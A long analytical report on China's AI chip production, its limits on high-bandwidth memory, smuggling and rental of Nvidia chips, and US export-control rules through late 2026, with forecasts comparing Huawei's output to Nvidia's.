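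China plans to expand quickly. Nikkei's sources describe a goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm within one to two years, and some mention another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. It was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022.

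The shorter of those timetables looks unrealistic. SMIC said in November that some equipment orders take more than 24 months to arrive, according to 24-ore's *SMIC*, a report based on Reuters. Machines it orders now may not be in place until late 2028.

### The foreign stockpile

Until 2026 Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts. It got round US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. These contained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the dies by mid-2026.

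Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US export controls took effect. The US government announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Including earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so they had enough for about 1.6 million chips.

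Epoch AI estimates what remained at the start of 2026 as follows. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, each holding 16 gigabytes. That makes 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025 Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Allowing for a fifth of packages to fail, those chips took

(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million gigabytes

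The remaining 45 million gigabytes of memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile unused. It estimated the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

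Making HBM is harder than making ordinary memory (DRAM) because the manufacturer has to stack several memory dies and connect them vertically. The dies can crack, warp or fail to bond. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for its eight-layer HBM3 are usable, and that 70% of stacks survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%.

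Taller stacks are less likely to survive production. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive and every layer carries the same risk, each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, and fewer than 60% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

CXMT's next product, HBM3E, has yields of 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard. In late October, CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

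CXMT has plenty of factory space for memory but uses little of it for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts the current shift to HBM3 at about 60,000 wafers a month. The lower estimate fits CXMT's filings better. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM.

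CXMT has good commercial reasons not to make more HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues still expect it to make more HBM, mainly because the Chinese government wants domestic AI chips.

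The supply of HBM seems to have limited Huawei's chip output more than the supply of logic dies did. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of those from TSMC, yet they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips. In trade talks that year, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. By September 2026, Chinese companies were paying several times the usual price for HBM on the grey market, and Huawei had raised its quoted prices for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

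The price of the Ascend 950PR also rose by about a third in 2026, from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, although the chip probably contains no HBM. Strong demand and more expensive ordinary memory could explain the increase, but so could a shortage of logic dies. HBM is the tightest limit on production of the chips that need it, but some other limits would remain if HBM supply increased.

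### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei's Chinese competitors depend on many of its suppliers. Cambricon, the best established of them, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. To do this, it needs more SMIC production capacity and more HBM. Its next chip, the Siyuan 690, was still in testing when TrendForce warned that large-scale production might slip to the second half of 2026. Cambricon had not formally launched the chip by September.

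Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. It gave ByteDance some chips that it had set aside for its own use. Alibaba designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and the search company Baidu has its own series. Epoch AI expects Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren, another designer, to take a growing share of Chinese HBM. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

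Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. On that basis, Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2026, including roughly 200,000 from Huawei's competitors. The comparison with Nvidia also leaves out other American companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate of Huawei's output from the memory available for each kind of chip.

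| Chip | Source of memory | Chips made | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 867,000 |

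Epoch AI's own median is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, or about 3.9 each, because they are mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips. The gap between the two companies is the product of a gap in volume and a gap in speed:

(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's computing power. If its chips were instead as fast as Nvidia's, it would produce about a quarter.

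The total of 1.5 million chips matches Huawei's own shipment forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The mix of chips is less certain. Large-scale deliveries of the 950DT were due only around the turn of the year, so many of the 320,000 in the table may not reach customers until 2027. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's.

Chips with foreign memory make up about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in the table. Most of that memory comes from the stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Huawei will have to replace that memory in 2027 just to keep its output steady.

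### What China could make with its own memory

Epoch AI also makes a comparison that counts only the chips Huawei can build with Chinese HBM. For 2026, these are the 240,000 950DTs in the third row of the table, which together have about 121,000 H100e of computing power. Nvidia makes nearly 200 times as much.

Most of that gap comes from memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, because its suppliers devote far more wafers to it and have much higher yields. Its chips also provide 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, and multiplying the two ratios gives the nearly 200-fold gap. The gap in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, is 71-fold.

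The 200-fold figure understates what China can make without foreign memory, because it leaves out the 950PR. If that chip's memory is Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Huawei could make about 990,000 chips in 2026 using only Chinese memory. Their combined computing power would be 500,000 H100e, or about one forty-sixth of Nvidia's output. But about three-quarters of that power comes from the 950PR, whose slower memory makes it poorly suited to tasks that need high bandwidth.

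### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

The forecasts below all count chips made. Percentages compare Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's in the same year, except in the last row.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 2027 | 2 million chips | 1% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |
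| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1 million H100e | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | about 11 million H100e | about 11% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic Chinese expansion | 2030 | 12–18 million H100e | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The Council on Foreign Relations forecasts come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). The median case starts from 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, and the high case doubles both. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's production grows by half each year, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027.

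McGuire considered 800,000 Huawei chips a very aggressive estimate for 2025, but that is now Epoch AI's central estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's median and high cases. McGuire's conclusion holds up better than the median chip count, because even the high case put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 uses Wang and colleagues' figures for CXMT's HBM wafers, but treats each figure as a year-end rate and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, as CXMT makes more wafers with better yields. But it expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte to grow from 2.7-fold to about 9-fold as Nvidia moves to faster chips,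 so the overall gap only halves, to about 100-fold.

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would change the result a good deal but would not close the gap. The smuggling case in the table would require more than $40 billion of HBM in a year, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Epoch AI assumes that in 2030 China will produce 2 million DRAM wafers a month, above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, with a 4-bit speed of 16,000 trillion operations per second and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's latest plan raises the chip's speed to 28,000 trillion. If the chip reaches that speed with no more memory than Epoch AI assumed, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 21 to 32 million H100s. That is less than a third of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030.

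Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about logic dies. They estimated in 2025 that SMIC could supply enough for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had enough HBM. With Chinese HBM, they put the number at 250,000 to 300,000. Five million 910Cs would equal 3.8 million H100e, or about a sixth of Nvidia's output this year. Making the dies for that many chips at a 30% yield would take about 35,000 wafers a month, which is just over half of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's 2026 capacity but well above Nikkei's figure for all of China. HBM is so scarce that the disagreement about SMIC's capacity makes little difference to chip output now, though it will matter a great deal once HBM is more plentiful.

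### What could make the low estimates wrong

China's HBM production could improve faster than expected. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to the 70% that SK Hynix achieves would nearly triple its output from the same wafers. Epoch AI already assumes some improvement by 2028, so only a faster rise would change its forecast. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*, the government is also pressing CXMT to share its technology with three other Chinese memory makers, which would give China more factories that could make HBM.

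Huawei could avoid HBM altogether, as it already has with the 950PR, a chip built only for prefill that now accounts for half its expected production. This surprised forecasters. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 includes no similar successor to the 950PR, but the company could change it. Making more chips without HBM would require more logic dies, so SMIC's capacity could become the limit.

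Huawei might also add computing power to each chip without adding memory. Nvidia may do the same with its Rubin Ultra, because HBM is scarce worldwide. This too would reduce the demand on CXMT for memory and increase the demand on SMIC for processors.

Better lithography machines would help China make more chips and faster ones. SMIC can make 7 nm-class chips with ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which export rules allowed into some of its factories as of 2025. Chinese-made equivalents would let it expand without waiting for imports. Extreme-ultraviolet machines would let it print denser chips. But even if a Chinese version arrived before 2030, SMIC would still have to install many of them and learn to produce chips at a good yield.

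The estimates could also prove too high. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up with the supply of HBM through 2028. If they can't, it treats its forecasts as upper limits on domestic output. Nvidia could also produce fewer chips than expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes TSMC's 3 nm process, which Nvidia needs for Rubin, as one of the biggest constraints on AI chips outside China. A shortage of 3 nm capacity would narrow the gap even if Huawei's output didn't increase.

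## How Chinese companies obtain foreign computing power

Chinese companies add to the small domestic supply of AI chips by importing chips under US licences, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in foreign data centres. Rental probably provides the most computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that Chinese companies would be able to use about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) abroad by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. That is nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips that Chinese designers will make this year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of another 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Licensed imports could have been almost as large, but the Chinese government has kept out most of the chips that the US government was willing to license.

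Two of these channels narrowed in the same week of November 2026, when Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments and the US began to require licences for large-scale rental.

### From the first controls to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, and BIS normally refused to grant one. The 2023 version also covered chips sent to other countries for entities headquartered in China, so Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the rule by buying chips for a data centre in Singapore.

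Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began to require a licence for the H20 too. Epoch AI estimates that these imports amounted to around 220,000 H100 equivalents. An H20 has roughly a sixth of the arithmetic speed of an H100, so this is about 1.3 million chips. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

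### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that the US would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds both, at 54,000 and 8,000.

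To qualify for this review, an exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Measured by total computing power, China can receive at most half as much of any product as US customers have received since it went on sale. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first. The buyer also has to prevent military users from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and seven other places.

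The easier review applies only to chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to install its own H200s in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, although it could rent the same chips, or better ones, from a Malaysian data centre.

### Why 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong

The US approved more than ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia told its Chinese clients that it hoped to ship a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. But Beijing had not agreed to the sales. Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December and considered a rule that would tie each H200 purchase to a set ratio of domestic chips. They also asked the large technology companies to consider Chinese chips first, according to Asia Times.

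By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should already have cleared the American controls. They still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They have 600,000 H100e of computing power, more than half of what all Chinese designers will make in 2026.

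Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and officials worry that imports would slow the domestic chip industry. But Chinese AI companies need Nvidia's chips, above all for training, so Beijing has so far rationed them. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The policy suits Huawei's chips, which come closest to Nvidia's in inference. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes.

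The shortage has driven up prices. At the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slower and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card were as fast as an H20, the order would provide about 500,000 H100e once Nvidia delivered it.

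On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping China licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At last year's Chinese server prices, which work out at about $37,500 per H200, that would be about 64,000 chips. Most of the stockpile in Hong Kong would have to come from other sales or not yet belong to the final customers.

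Kress gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits are one plausible cause, since further shipments might only have added to the chips in storage. Political pressure in Washington is another. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued hardest for exports to China, had left the week before, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Journalists have linked Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, to missing chips. On the day Kress announced the halt, Nvidia also said it was forming a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang returned on 23 November, but analysts still expect Nvidia to be more cautious about China.

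### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, points out that export controls govern the sale of a chip but do not verify where it ends up. Investigators usually reconstruct a smuggling case from shipping and payment records months or years later. But selling the chips is legal inside China, so journalists have been able to interview dealers there.

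Epoch AI uses these two kinds of evidence to estimate the same quantity twice. Its first estimate covers chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged cases in 2024 and 2025 totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported, a difference of about 111,000 H100e.

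To get from allegations to a total, Epoch AI in effect calculates

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Both shares are uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, but other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of all the diverted chips arrived there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero because the evidence comes from news reports rather than an indictment.

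The share of smuggling that is detected is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. This assumption affects the estimated total more than any other. The median estimate of 530,000 diverted H100e implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100e actually reached China. Based on the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%.

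The second estimate concerns resale inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. These ranges come from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, which relied on press investigations. In one, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, but spoke to only 11.

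| Estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Epoch AI combines its estimates by averaging thousands of random draws from the two models, with more weight on diversion. Very high totals are possible but unlikely in both models, and averaging spreads their influence, which is why the combined median is closer to the higher estimate. Averaging also makes the range narrower than in either model. The narrower range is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in the evidence for both.

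Zakaria's lower figure builds on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, so the two estimates are not independent. They are closer in number of chips (378,000 and 466,000) than in computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast Blackwell models. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support this assumption.

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Some of the growth followed the US restriction on the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months while the restriction was in force. No comparable estimate exists for 2026, but dealers were still offering Blackwell servers on the mainland in October, at more than 20 million yuan each. That month US authorities arrested the owner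 of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging more than $300 million worth of illegal exports.

### What Malaysian trade figures add

Another sign of smuggling is that China records far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China. According to Outlook India, a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found the trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025.

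In Epoch AI's database, the alleged Supermicro shipments, about half of them Blackwell chips, cost around $18,000 per H100e, while chips in one large case involving only H100s cost $25,000 each. At those prices, $3 billion would buy roughly 120,000 to 170,000 H100e, or about a fifth to a quarter of the median estimate of all smuggling, a share that one country could plausibly account for.

Customs data can't confirm large-scale smuggling, because they record the value of servers but not which chips are inside. Countries also record trade differently. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Hong Kong, China may record it as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The mismatch makes it more likely that large-scale smuggling is taking place, but doesn't show how much.

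### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Chinese companies can't legally import Blackwell chips, but training for some of their best models probably began on them. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published an analysis of open-weight models from four Chinese developers. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) describes the method.

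Before training starts, a program sets the model's parameters to random numbers. It generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed and procedure always give the same numbers. An Nvidia chip divides this job among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects which random number goes to which parameter. Hopper chips have 132 cores, Blackwell B200s and B300s have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training changes the parameters but leaves faint traces of their first values. The researchers tried different chip configurations and seeds until they found ones that reproduced those traces.

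Six models released since April 2026, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The researchers confirmed the result for two of the six on real Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of cores in the calculation. The only other explanation they found was specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. They ruled it out for one model and consider it very unlikely for the rest.

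This is strong evidence of which chips created the first random numbers, but weaker evidence of which chips did the training that followed, because a developer could in principle have switched to other chips. The researchers say it "supports, without proving" training on Blackwell, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). They also have little confidence in their estimates of how many chips each developer used.

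The traces also do not show whether a chip was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia. Moonshot AI may have used both kinds. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as demand for the chips moved out of China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

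According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. Renting carried less risk than smuggling and gave access to newer chips than the licensed H200.

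The Institute for Progress expected the computing power available to Chinese companies in foreign data centres to grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It made this projection before the US restricted rental, so the 2.8 million figure does not account for the new rule. The 1 million figure is also uncertain because cloud companies rarely publish their contracts. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that foreign data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, while ChinaTalk puts the share from remote access at about a fifth. If the 1 million figure is right, those shares imply that the total available to Chinese companies is about 3.3 million or 5 million H100e, respectively.

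### The remote access rule

On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales. It came into force on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, the threshold is

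12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

or about 750. Only 222 of Nvidia's B300s, roughly three racks of 72, would reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that the US never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A cluster at the threshold is of little use for training a leading model. The 70-billion-parameter model that 10,000 H100s could train in about 18 days would take 758 H100s about eight months. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing a larger cluster among buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work "as a unified whole". To keep using 1 million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread their work over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

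The rule also covers indirect customers, for example when a data centre serves a Singaporean company that is training a model for a Chinese one. Exporters have to find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rental outright. It also exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems on a huge scale. It does not cover any system that generates new content, such as a chatbot.

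Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but needs a licence under the remote access provision if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight also describe a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for companies the US has approved in advance.

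Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's first effects came within days. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to an analyst at Maybank, and Chinese companies warned of delays to their plans.

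### Doubts about the government's authority

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these. BIS therefore regulates the hardware. If a data centre starts using its chips for restricted customers, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. This brings chips already installed abroad under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

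WilmerHale doubt that the Act gives BIS all the powers it has claimed. They cite BIS's earlier advice that its rules did not cover computing services, and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's legal case is stronger for new exports. Months before the rule, Carnegie argued that BIS could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip export licences. That argument is harder to apply to chips that left the United States earlier without such conditions. WilmerHale also note that the 90-day provision does not identify which existing prohibition the licences would lift.

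BIS also argues that some rentals were already illegal. It now says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips exported for a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS (2026) appears to have taken a less strict approach in May, when it told legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", its guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had.

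Even if a court rejected some of these claims, BIS could still put pressure on data centre operators, which need a steady supply of new American chips. It can refuse to license exports to operators that keep serving Chinese customers without permission. How much of the projected 1 million H100e remains available after February will therefore depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

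## How the world's AI computing power is divided among countries

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. These shares count chips by location, regardless of who owns them, and the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Other published figures for China range from 5% to 15%. Most of this variation comes from whether a figure includes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, or only the data centres that researchers know about.

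### Where new chips have gone

Epoch AI estimates how AI computing power is divided among countries by combining customs records with data on domestic chip production. According to a yearly breakdown of these estimates in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the US received 60 to 63% of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the world's chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there was about half as fast as the world average.

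Customs records don't identify chips, so estimates based on these records have to assume a price per unit of computing power. Countries' records can also conflict. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's. At the prices in known smuggling cases, that amount would buy at most 180,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), less than 1% of the world's stock. A gap of that size hardly changes China's share, though there could be others like it.

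### Why Chinese companies seem to own only 5%

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies instead of countries, and attributes just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the Chinese category covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It excludes smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

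Adding them back roughly doubles the figure. The table below uses Aqib Zakaria's counts for ChinaTalk, except in the smuggling row, which uses Epoch AI's median. Shares are of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide when Zakaria wrote in April 2026.

| Chips in China, around the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2.3% |
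| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 3.5% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 200,000 | 1.0% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| All | 2,020,000 | about 10% |

The first two rows add up to 5.8%, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure, and the total matches its customs-based share. The match is partly a coincidence, because the customs estimate covers six more months and probably misses some smuggling. Still, it suggests that the 5% and the 10% describe much the same stock of chips.

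According to a Chinese government speech, China had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is between the table's totals without and with smuggled chips.

### What Chinese companies can use

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Zakaria estimates at about 1 million H100e. Including these and a lower figure for smuggling, Zakaria's median estimate of the total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (Nick Corvino's companion piece for ChinaTalk gives Zakaria's total as 2.7 million.) The median is 14% of the 20 million H100e worldwide. A table of national shares that counts rented chips as China's has to subtract them from Malaysia and the other countries where they are located, or the shares will add up to more than 100%.

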